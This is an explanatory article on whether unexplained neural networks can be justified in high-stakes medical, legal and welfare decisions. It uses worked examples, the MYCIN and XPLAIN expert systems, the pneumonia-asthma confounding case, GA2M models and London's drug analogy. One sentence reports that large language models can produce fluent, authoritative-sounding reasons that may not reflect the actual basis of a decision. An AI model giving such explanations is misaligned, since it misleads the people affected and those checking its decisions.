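# Whether unexplained neural networks can be justified in high-risk decisions

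## How rule-based systems and neural networks reach a decision

Hospitals, courts, banks and public agencies use computer programs to help decide who gets a treatment, bail, a loan or a benefit. Some of these programs are rule-based systems, which apply explicit if-then rules, usually written by people. Others are neural networks, which compute their output through layers of weighted sums, using weights learned from data. A rule-based system can list the rules behind each conclusion. Neural networks are often more accurate, but people can't tell why a network produced an output by reading its weights. This lack of explanation matters most in high-risk settings, where a wrong decision can seriously harm a person's health, liberty, income or rights. People still disagree about whether accuracy alone can justify using an unexplained model in these settings. In medicine, according to *Scientific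 Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026), writers still disagree on whether an explanation must meet scientific and causal standards or whether good performance is enough.

### A decision by rules

Take an invented program that advises on chest infections with three rules:

1. If the patient has a temperature above 38 °C and a cough, then suspect a chest infection.
2. If there is a suspected chest infection and the patient takes 30 or more breaths a minute, then treat the infection as severe.
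3. If the infection is severe and the patient is 65 or older, then advise admission to hospital.

A woman of 71 arrives with a cough and a temperature of 38.6 °C, taking 32 breaths a minute. The program applies the rules in turn and keeps a record:

```
Facts:   temperature 38.6, cough, 32 breaths a minute, age 71
Rule 1:  38.6 is above 38, cough present      -> suspected chest infection
Rule 2:  suspected infection, 32 is 30 or more -> severe infection
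Rule 3:  severe infection, 71 is 65 or more    -> advise admission
```

Such a record of the steps is called a trace. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes how MYCIN, an early medical expert system, answered users' "why" and "how" questions by showing them its trace. A doctor can use a trace to dispute the steps behind the advice. For example, if the nurse miscounted and the patient takes only 24 breaths a minute, rule 2 no longer applies and the advice is no longer supported.

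A rule-based system can still be hard for people to follow, and its decisions can still be unfair. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the American state platforms that decide eligibility for benefits, where programmers write the rules by hand. Thousands of intersecting rules can be too many for a person to keep in mind, and these platforms typically failed because someone had coded a rule wrongly. Even a short, legible rule can do harm. For example, a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six months may exclude women on maternity leave.

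Algorithms can also learn rules from data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a list of rules learned from Florida court records. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list is an interpretable model, which means it is simple or structured enough for people to follow its actual calculation. A formula can also be interpretable. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a child-welfare score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which adds up weighted facts about a family. Auditors can inspect each weight.

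### A decision by a neural network

A network small enough to work out by hand shows where the difficulty begins. It has two yes/no inputs, A and B, which might be two findings about a patient. Each counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The network first computes two intermediate values, called hidden units, and then combines them into a risk between 0 and 1:

- h1 = max(0, 2A − B)
- h2 = max(0, 3B − A)
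- risk = sigmoid(1.5·h1 − 0.5·h2 − 0.2)

The expression max(0, …) replaces any negative result with zero. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. Two inputs allow four kinds of patient:

| A | B | h1 | h2 | Sum before the sigmoid | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1.7 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.8 | 0.94 |
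| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.57 |

Adding B lowers the risk from 0.94 to 0.57 when A is present, and from 0.45 to 0.15 when A is absent. With A present, B lowers hidden unit h1 from 2 to 1 and raises hidden unit h2 from 0 to 2, which together takes 2.5 off the sum. With A absent, h1 is already at zero and cannot fall further, so B acts only through h2 and takes off 1.5. Because B's effect depends on A, a rule of the form "if B, lower the risk by this much" cannot describe it.

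Four rules, one for each row of the table, would still describe this network completely. But the number of rows doubles with each added yes/no input, so 30 inputs give more than a billion rows. An X-ray image has many thousands of inputs, each with many possible values.

The weights in this example were picked by hand to keep the arithmetic short. In a real network, a training procedure finds them. It starts with arbitrary weights, compares the network's outputs with the known answers for a set of examples, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody decides what any weight should stand for. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that designers with full access to this process may still not understand how their network learns.

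When a neural network has billions of weights, no one can in practice even read through its calculation. A person who checked one weight a second, without sleeping, would need almost 32 years for the first billion. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone can finish a full review of the old version.

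Size is only one reason a neural network can be hard to understand. *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (2026) distinguishes structural opacity, where people cannot follow the computation, from semantic opacity, where they can follow it but cannot connect its parts to anything meaningful in the field. The toy network has no structural opacity, but "twice A less B, or zero" corresponds to nothing a doctor would recognise, and a larger network may contain millions of such quantities.

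### Three sources of opacity

A model is opaque, or a black box, when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons for this opacity, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) restates for medical AI.

One source of opacity is deliberate secrecy. The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Rudin concludes from its documentation that COMPAS would count as an interpretable model if its owner published it. Another source is a lack of technical skill. A judge who never learned statistics may be unable to understand even a published formula. The last is scale and complexity, which Burrell describes as a mismatch between optimisation over very many dimensions and the way people reason.

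Each source of opacity needs a different remedy. Disclosure ends secrecy, and training or an expert witness can make up for missing skill, but these remedies do little about scale. The House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence observed in its 2018 report *AI in the UK* that access to a system's source code will not necessarily reveal why it made a particular decision. The hard cases in the dispute over accuracy and explanation are therefore the models that stay opaque even to experts with full access and plenty of time.

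Opacity also varies from person to person, and *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) treats it as a relation between a person and a system. A bank may know exactly why its program refused a loan while the applicant knows nothing, but the bank could explain the refusal whenever it chose.

### Four things called an explanation

People who demand an explanation may be asking for any of four things, and a system can supply one of them without the others.

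A trace records the steps that a system took. For a neural network, it is the full list of multiplications and additions behind an output. This list is a faithful explanation in the strict sense, because it matches what the model computed, but at a realistic size it is useless to a human reader. Many early expert systems gave readable traces that only put their rules into words. The literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) reports that researchers found these traces inadequate and began to develop justifications.

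A justification shows that a system's actions are reasonable given the principles of its field. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) takes this definition from William Swartout, who worked on expert systems. A justification for the chest-infection program would explain why fast breathing signals danger and why age makes the danger worse. The three rules include none of this, so a program can apply them perfectly and print a flawless trace without containing any medical reasons.

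A summary of general behaviour describes how a model's outputs tend to vary with its inputs. Most post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces afterwards, are of this kind, and Rudin prefers to call them "summaries of predictions". The toy network shows how such a summary can mislead. If the four kinds of patient are equally common, B lowers the risk by about 0.33 on average. But it lowers the risk by about 0.37 for patients with A and 0.30 for those without, so the average is wrong for every patient.

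Reasons given to the affected person serve another purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know whether the refusal was fair and what to do about it. "With $1,000 less debt you would have qualified", adapted from an example of Rudin's, may help that person more than any trace would, though it leaves out almost everything about the model. Rystrøm and colleagues link such reasons to the rule of law, because people need them to contest a decision. They also warn that large language models, the networks behind chatbots, can produce fluent reasons that may not reflect the actual basis of the decision, and that a persuasive tone can make these reasons look authoritative.

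### How to measure accuracy

"Accurate" needs as much care as "explained". Suppose a model screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a disease:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the person | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Model clears the person | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model detects, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears, here 810 of 900, also 90%. The model is right about 900 of the 1,000 people. A program that cleared everyone would also be right about 900, but it would detect no disease, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a model detects an uncommon condition.

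Most models output a score, and someone has to choose the level above which it counts as a warning. A lower level catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve) measures performance across all possible levels. It is the chance that the model scores a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose the toy network gives two sick patients scores of 0.94 and 0.45, and two healthy patients 0.57 and 0.15. The sick patient scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, so the AUC is 0.75.

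Differences between competitive models are often much smaller than that. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input. In 1,000 random pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black box would rank about 17 more pairs correctly. Whether that gain justifies giving up a readable model depends on more than these figures.

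Such figures hold only for the people and conditions of the test. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the screening model would flag 9 sick people and 99 healthy ones in a clinic where 10 people in 1,000 have the disease. Sensitivity and specificity can also drop in a new setting. Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the image, which describes the equipment and has no medical content. This shortcut can fail where the equipment differs. Validation means testing a model on the people, task and setting it is meant for, not only on the data its developers used to build it.

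### Three answers to the question

The strictest answer is that an unexplained model is never acceptable in a high-risk setting. The Lords committee came close to this position in 2018. It held that an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life should not be deployed unless it can generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions, and it accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks. It also wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in certain safety-critical cases, even if it was less accurate. *Let’s begin by removing ‘black box’ algorithms from core public agencies*, a set of recommendations from the AI Now Institute in 2017, says that criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education agencies should stop using black boxes and should, at a minimum, require public auditing and testing. How much the strict answer rules out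 depends on the kind of explanation it requires. Almost any network can pass if a post-hoc summary is enough, but large networks fail if the explanation must be a readable and faithful account of the computation.

Rudin instead proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no one should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. She adds that she had not yet come across a high-stakes application that needed a fully black-box model. If that holds generally, her rule forbids nearly everything the strict answer forbids, though it still allows a neural network where no interpretable model performs as well. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) similarly proposes making interpretable models, or hybrids that ensure interpretability, the default for clinical decisions.

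Others hold that an unexplained model is acceptable wherever validation shows it outperforms the alternatives. Experts from the University of Edinburgh proposed to the Lords committee that critical systems be licensed if they pass standardised tests, whatever their internal mechanism. Six years later, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) advised accepting that some models will remain unexplainable and concentrating on verifying their outputs. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) compares this to ordinary professional trust, in which people rely on certified results without understanding how they were produced. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) adds that users should ideally know which kinds of cases a tool is more likely to get wrong, and that measuring its performance is the way to find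 out.

The validation standard's verdicts depend on what the network is compared with. They are nearly the same as those of Rudin's standard if the comparison is with the best interpretable model anyone could build. If the comparison is with current practice, such as a doctor working unaided, the standard would allow a network that beats the doctor even if nobody had tried to build an interpretable model for the same task. The model's role may also matter. Justin Blackman and colleagues reviewed the medical debate in 2025 and found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but no equally compelling case against all unexplained medical AI.

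## What two medical projects showed about explaining rules and networks

Two American medical projects complicate the common assumption that moving from rules to networks weakens explanation because the program no longer has a readable trace. MYCIN, a rule-based system that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, could show doctors the rules behind its advice, but one of its developers found that the rules left out the reasons that justified them. In the 1990s, another team trained neural networks to predict which pneumonia patients would die, then decided against using them on patients because nobody could read what the networks had learned. The computer scientist Bruce Buchanan worked on both projects.

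### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and later for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. It worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism behind an infection. It gathered every rule with a conclusion about the organism and checked each rule's conditions. If a condition was unknown, the program made finding it a new goal and applied the rules relevant to it. If those rules didn't provide an answer, it prompted the doctor for one.

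William Clancey's main example in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* is Rule 543, the "steroids rule". It applies when a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking corticosteroids and there is only circumstantial evidence of what caused the infection. The rule suggests *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The numbers are certainty factors, which express how strongly the rule supports a conclusion when all its conditions hold.

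In the consultation that Clancey reproduces, the program asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor can type WHY instead of answering, and can repeat the command to see further up the chain:

| Command | Rule shown | Content of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| First WHY | 343 | A patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed |
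| Second WHY | 395 | A patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids |
| Third WHY | 543 | Corticosteroids in bacterial meningitis point to *E. coli* and the two other organisms |

The doctor then answered no. The program concluded from that one answer that the patient had not received steroids, so Rule 543 did not apply. It never asked about steroids directly. When the doctor later asked how it had ruled out steroids, the program cited Rule 395 and the earlier question.

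*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes a "history tree" in which the program recorded each goal of a consultation, the rules it had tried and the reason any rule had failed. The program answered WHY by moving up the tree towards the main goal, and HOW by moving down towards the evidence. In one example, a doctor asks how the program established that an organism can live with or without oxygen. The program cites Rule 027, which supported that conclusion at 0.8 and the alternative, that the organism lives without oxygen, at 0.2. When the doctor asks about the result of a laboratory stain, the program replies that the doctor supplied it in answer to question 11.

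The developers built all the rules from about 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into a sentence. These explanations were faithful because they came from the same rules that produced the advice.

### Rules without their reasons

Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON, and found that they explained little. His best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls writing an essay about it a few months after he joined the project in 1975. He understood every word of the rule but could not see why it was correct.

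The reason is that tetracycline settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, which people do not want. The rule includes neither the biology nor the social judgment, and MYCIN could follow it perfectly without them. But a doctor needs the reason to know when to make an exception. If a child has a life-threatening infection and no other drug will work, stained teeth may be acceptable. A doctor who knows only the rule cannot tell whether breaking it would stain the child's teeth or do something far worse.

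Rule 543 has the same gap. Steroids weaken the immune response, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. MYCIN's knowledge base did not describe this process or, Clancey notes, even record that *E. coli* is a bacterium. The certainty factors also contained unstated judgments. According to Clancey, they combined the strength of the evidence with the importance of considering a diagnosis when choosing treatment, so the 0.4 for *E. coli* should not be read as a 40% chance.

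MYCIN also could not explain the order of its questions. Within a rule, the order of the conditions often had a purpose. For example, one rule checked that the patient was over 17 before it considered alcoholism, because the people who wrote it assumed that children are not alcoholics. Between rules, the order usually had no medical purpose. The program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which they had been entered. It could consider alcoholism before steroids only because Rule 535 had a lower number than Rule 543. A trace shows the sequence of questions but does not show a doctor which parts of it reflect medical strategy.

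Clancey found that doctors often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or gave slow and tentative reasons, so the people who wrote the rules had not simply been careless. The steps between evidence and conclusion usually stay the same from one patient to the next, so an expert doesn't need to think through them each time. Clancey also did not think the team could solve the problem by rewriting every rule as a chain of causes, because doctors cannot observe many of the steps, such as an organism's route through the body, and often work them out from the diagnosis.

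He did write a program that supplied some of the missing reasons. It restated the conditions in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a general account of infection. For a rule about alcoholism, its explanation was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. The reader still had to know how the organisms travel from the lungs to the brain.

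A justification can also be false and still satisfy people. Medical students used the explanation "bacteria eat glucose" to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Biologists had discredited this explanation, but it remained useful for this purpose. By 1993, Clancey had come to doubt that any justification objectively records why a rule is right, because people can construct many rationalisations for or against the same rule. He thought it more useful to record how the previous version of a rule had failed in practice.

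### Swartout's attempt to supply the reasons

William Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, compared such programs to a cook who can make a cake rise by following a recipe, without knowing why it includes baking powder. The programmer needs medical reasons to write the program, but the program can run without them, so they never become part of it.

His test case was a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and junior doctors used the program and asked questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a figure, some asked why an action was sensible, and some did not understand the program's questions. The program could describe its calculations. For a patient with high blood calcium, it could report that it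 had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75, but not that calcium makes digitalis more dangerous.

*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes a system that wrote the advice program and recorded its reasons. People first gave the system a model of medical causes and a set of general principles for treatment. The model included the fact that low potassium, high calcium and digitalis each make it easier for parts of the heart other than its natural pacemaker to set the beat, which can lead to a fatal rhythm. One of the principles was to give less of a drug to any patient with a condition that adds to the drug's dangers.

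XPLAIN started from the goal "administer digitalis" and broke it into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate poisoning. It then searched the causal model for conditions that fitted the principle, found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a check for each. When a doctor asked why the finished program needed the patient's potassium level, XPLAIN could use its record of these steps to explain that low potassium and digitalis affect the heart in the same way, so the program lowers the dose when potassium is low.

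Writing down the reasons also exposed a medical mistake. The old program had treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as increasing patients' sensitivity to digitalis. Myxedema did not fit the principle because its effect did not add to the others in the required way. Swartout checked the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up. The program needed to account for this in a different part of the calculation. A trace of the old program would have shown the step but not that it was wrong.

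XPLAIN rebuilt major parts of the digitalis program, but Swartout had yet to add others, such as the routines that judge whether a patient is improving and the model of how the body removes the drug. XPLAIN could not explain some of its technical conditions, including the one that exposed the myxedema mistake. Its justifications also depended on people entering the right medical facts into the causal model.

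This approach helps little with a trained network, because no one writes down medical reasons as training adjusts the weights. Swartout considered whether a system could instead recover the reasons from a finished program. He expected this to require as much medical knowledge as writing the program, and warned that the same program might fit more than one set of reasons. Post-hoc explanations of networks face a similar difficulty.

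### MYCIN's performance and why doctors never used it

In 1979, Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested the quality of MYCIN's prescriptions in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A doctor who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records. The researchers collected ten prescriptions for each case: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had received, and those of five Stanford specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a junior doctor and a medical student. Eight outside experts judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

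| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, of 80 | Cases accepted by most experts, of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 to 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

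MYCIN received the most acceptable ratings, but only two more out of 80 than the best specialist. Ten cases are too few to establish that it was better than that specialist, but they support the finding that it performed at about the level of experts. The experts often disagreed with one another. In one case, four prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted a second drug and rejected MYCIN's advice.

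The experts who evaluated MYCIN saw only its prescriptions, not its reasoning trace, so an opaque model with the same prescriptions would have received the same score. The best evidence for MYCIN, a system known for being explainable, was therefore a test of its outputs.

Neither this result nor the explanations led to routine use. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the MYCIN team gives "mundane reasons" for this. Most doctors seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. A consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour when the machine was busy. Two of the project's medical experts were leaving Stanford, funding was hard to find, and the researchers wanted to work on newer designs.

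The team stopped developing MYCIN in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made its knowledge out of date. Doctors the team surveyed in 1980 ranked explanation as the most important requirement for such a system. MYCIN already gave explanations, but the team still expected doctors to reject it. For its successor, the cancer-treatment program ONCOCIN, the team studied the clinic's routine first and cut the doctor's time at the terminal to between five and seven minutes. ONCOCIN went into limited use at Stanford in 1981.

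### The pneumonia network and the asthma rule

In the pneumonia project, readability influenced the choice of model before any model was used on patients. The team wanted to identify low-risk patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods, building each model from the records of 9,847 patients and testing it on 4,352 others.

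The neural networks were the most accurate models. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that on one dataset a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical model that adds up weighted facts about a patient. On the dataset of 14,199 patients that Cooper and colleagues used, the gap was only about 0.02.

A separate program was learning if-then rules from the same kind of records. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Rich Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls taking the rule to the project's doctors. They regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma notice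 breathing trouble and seek care sooner, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

A hypothetical example shows why the pattern was dangerous. Suppose 20% of asthmatic patients would die if treated at home but only 4% die in intensive care, while 10% of other patients die under ordinary care. If hospitals send every asthmatic patient to intensive care, the records contain only the 4% death rate for these patients. A model that fits the records perfectly will rank asthmatic patients as the safest group. If a hospital then sends its "safest" patients home, the death rate among asthmatic patients rises from 4% to 20%. This is a form of confounding, in which the records mix up the effect of the illness with the effect of the treatment.

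The team assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. Caruana and colleagues stress that this problem alone did not rule the networks out, because the team could have fixed it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs or retraining the network without asthmatic patients. But the team worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. Pregnant women might also receive especially careful treatment, so a network might rate them as safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

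Caruana published this account about twenty years after the events. Another paper from the project, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), whose authors include Cooper and Caruana, calls instead for models with the highest possible predictive performance. The project's members evidently kept pursuing accuracy despite the asthma rule.

### A readable model for the same patients

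In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model. This kind of model gives each fact about a patient its own curve and adds the results together:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death. The function g converts that probability to log odds, a scale on which contributions can be added. β₀ is the starting value for an average patient, and each fⱼ is a curve showing how one fact, xⱼ, raises or lowers the risk. In logistic regression every curve has to be a straight line, but here it can take almost any shape. The researchers also used an extended version, called GA2M, which adds terms for pairs of facts:

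g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A person can check the pneumonia model's predictions by hand. The starting value is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. An age of 86 adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5 °C adds at least 1. If the patient is otherwise average, the total is about −0.85, and 1/(1 + e^0.85) gives a risk of 30%. The model had 46 single terms and 10 pairs, selected in training from 1,035 possible pairs. Doctors could look at every pair on a coloured grid.

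The team compared the AUC of five methods on this task and on a larger one, which was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs (GA2M) | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

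Random forests and LogitBoost combine many small decision trees and are hard to read. The readable GA2M did best on pneumonia and almost tied with LogitBoost on the other task. The comparison does not include a neural network, though Caruana says the new model matches the best networks the team trained on this dataset in the 1990s. It also can't explain the larger gap from the 1990s, because the 0.86 and 0.77 came from the other dataset. Some of GA2M's improvement over logistic regression had little to do with the type of model. Logistic regression received age and other measurements in broad bands chosen by experts, and when the researchers gave GA2M the same bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

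The new model had learned to associate asthma with lower risk, and this time the researchers could see it on a graph. They could delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to protect patients, probably for similar reasons. The heart-rate curve revealed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, because hospital staff had entered every rate they considered normal as zero.

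Editing the model requires knowledge that the records do not contain. If nearly all asthmatic patients received intensive care, the data cannot show how high the new asthma term should be. The correction will probably also make the model look worse on the test patients, since its predictions will match the recorded deaths less closely. A team that judged changes by AUC alone would probably reject the edit that made the model safer.

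Models also become harder to read as they grow. The model for return to hospital had more than 4,000 terms, so the researchers showed only the six that contributed most to the risk of each of three patients. They warn against treating any of the graphs as evidence of cause. For example, the risk of death from pneumonia jumps at around age 67, which might reflect retirement, a change of insurance or chance.

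### London's reply

Alex John London, who defends the use of well-tested opaque models in medicine, argues that the pneumonia network correctly predicted that asthmatic patients had a lower risk of dying under standard care. It was wrong only if people expected it to predict what would happen without that care. Hospitals could still have used it to find patients who were likely to die despite standard care and might need more treatment. London concludes that developers should work out which decisions their data can support, test the model on exactly those decisions and forbid other uses. He adds that readable models are also risky, because people may mistake a plausible pattern for a cause and act on it.

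Caruana agrees with much of this. He accepts that whether a model is correct depends on its use, and points out that an insurer setting prices would want the model to treat asthma as lowering risk. The two disagree about how a hospital can find out that a model does not suit its purpose.

London is right that the network's AUC was never good evidence for sending patients home. The test patients came from the same hospital records as the training patients and had received the same kinds of treatment. A high score showed that the network could predict deaths among patients treated in hospital, but the team needed to know who would survive at home. Nobody had validated the network for that purpose, so the case is a poor example of a proven model that people rejected only because they could not understand how it worked.

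Readable models had the same flaw. The rule learner, logistic regression and the 2015 model all learned that asthma lowers risk. People recognised the problem because they knew something about asthma, but they missed less obvious patterns for years. The 1990s team had a readable logistic regression model but, according to Caruana and colleagues, did not recognise the problems with chest pain and chronic lung disease.

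But London's remedy would not necessarily have caught the problem in time. He suggests that with fuller records of treatment, even a simple model would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. That works only if the records include enough comparable asthmatic patients who did not receive intensive care. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana uses the example of a hospital that gives aspirin to every patient with certain heart conditions. No model can learn from the hospital's records what happens to those patients without aspirin. A clinical trial could answer such questions. But a trial of the pneumonia network might have sent asthmatic patients home before anyone noticed the danger, whereas reading one rule revealed it without putting patients at risk.

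Besides reading a model or trusting its score, the team could have tested the network directly by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the predictions. They could have repeated this for each of the 46 facts recorded about a patient. Such tests might also have found the chest-pain pattern, although the number of combinations soon becomes too large to check in full.

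The two cases show that the usual contrast between rules and networks is too simple. A network lacks the readable trace that rules provide, but neither MYCIN's rules nor the asthma rule contained their own justification. The advantage of the rules was that a person could read them and notice that something needed explaining. Clancey questioned the tetracycline rule because he could not see why it was right, and the pneumonia team questioned the asthma rule because it looked wrong. In both cases, the explanation came from medical knowledge outside the program. Two cases cannot show how often opaque models hide dangerous patterns or how often readable ones prevent harm, and there are no patient outcomes to compare because neither MYCIN nor the pneumonia network entered routine use.

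## Arguments that tested accuracy can justify an unexplained model

London's reply to the asthma case was part of a wider argument in 2019 that doctors should judge an opaque model much as they judge a drug, by testing whether it works. Some other philosophers defend opaque models by arguing that a reliable process gives people good reason to believe its results even if they cannot follow it. Others argue that people expect machines to give explanations that human experts could not give either.

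### London's argument from medicine

London starts from an old ideal of expertise, in which an expert can explain why a method works. Structural engineers come close to it, because they can calculate how a bridge will behave under load before anyone builds it. He argues in five steps that medicine seldom allows this:

1. Medical knowledge of causes is incomplete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.
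2. Theories about causes often fail when researchers test them. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach phase III, the large late-stage trials, fail there.
3. Trust in plausible theories has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer returning. A theory of drug action led doctors to treat end-stage breast cancer with high-dose chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant. Clinical trials showed that both theories were false.
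4. Doctors' own judgment is often opaque. Their patients differ from the people in trials, so they adjust treatment for age, other illnesses and much else. It may be unclear what information they used, or whether equally qualified doctors would agree.
5. Where knowledge of causes is this poor, careful testing is better evidence than an explanation. A less accurate model misses more disease or sends more healthy people for unnecessary tests. Unless patients gain something in return, London concludes, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice".

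To illustrate his argument, suppose 1,000 of the people a hospital screens have cancer. A network with a sensitivity of 93% finds 930 of them, and a readable model with a sensitivity of 90% finds 900. If the two models raise equally many false alarms, the hospital that chooses the readable one misses 30 more cancers. Anyone who defends that choice has to explain how it benefits patients.

The argument depends on that gap in accuracy. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, by Blackman and colleagues, gives a mathematical reason to expect one. Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model cannot be more accurate than the best model overall. This is true, but the gap may still be zero, and no development team can be sure of finding the best model of either kind.

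London also attaches conditions. Regulators should enforce the limit he proposed in the asthma case, that hospitals use a model only for tasks on which it has been validated. Developers should test the model on several datasets that reflect the variety of real settings, and look for conditions in which it is no longer accurate. Before hospitals adopt it, researchers should compare it with standard care in prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time and measure outcomes that matter to their health. Hospitals should then keep auditing it as their patients and practices change.

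These conditions answer the objection that accuracy on a test is not the same as benefit. A network could find more tumours than doctors do and help nobody, if the extra tumours would never have caused harm. Test accuracy shows only that the network's outputs match the recorded answers, so a trial is needed to find out whether patients do better. But the conditions also narrow the argument considerably, because a high AUC alone does not meet London's standard.

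### How far a model resembles a drug

In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) argue that the comparison with aspirin has two weak points. Unlike aspirin, which works the same way from year to year, many algorithms change as they receive new data. The way an algorithm works also depends on the people who build it, whereas the way aspirin works is a fact of nature.

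An algorithm can go out of date without changing. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that rates the severity of patients' cancers. It learns that patients from an area where a factory releases poisons tend to have severe cancers, so it rates their unclear scans as serious. The factory then closes and the extra risk disappears, but the model still rates unclear scans from that area as serious.

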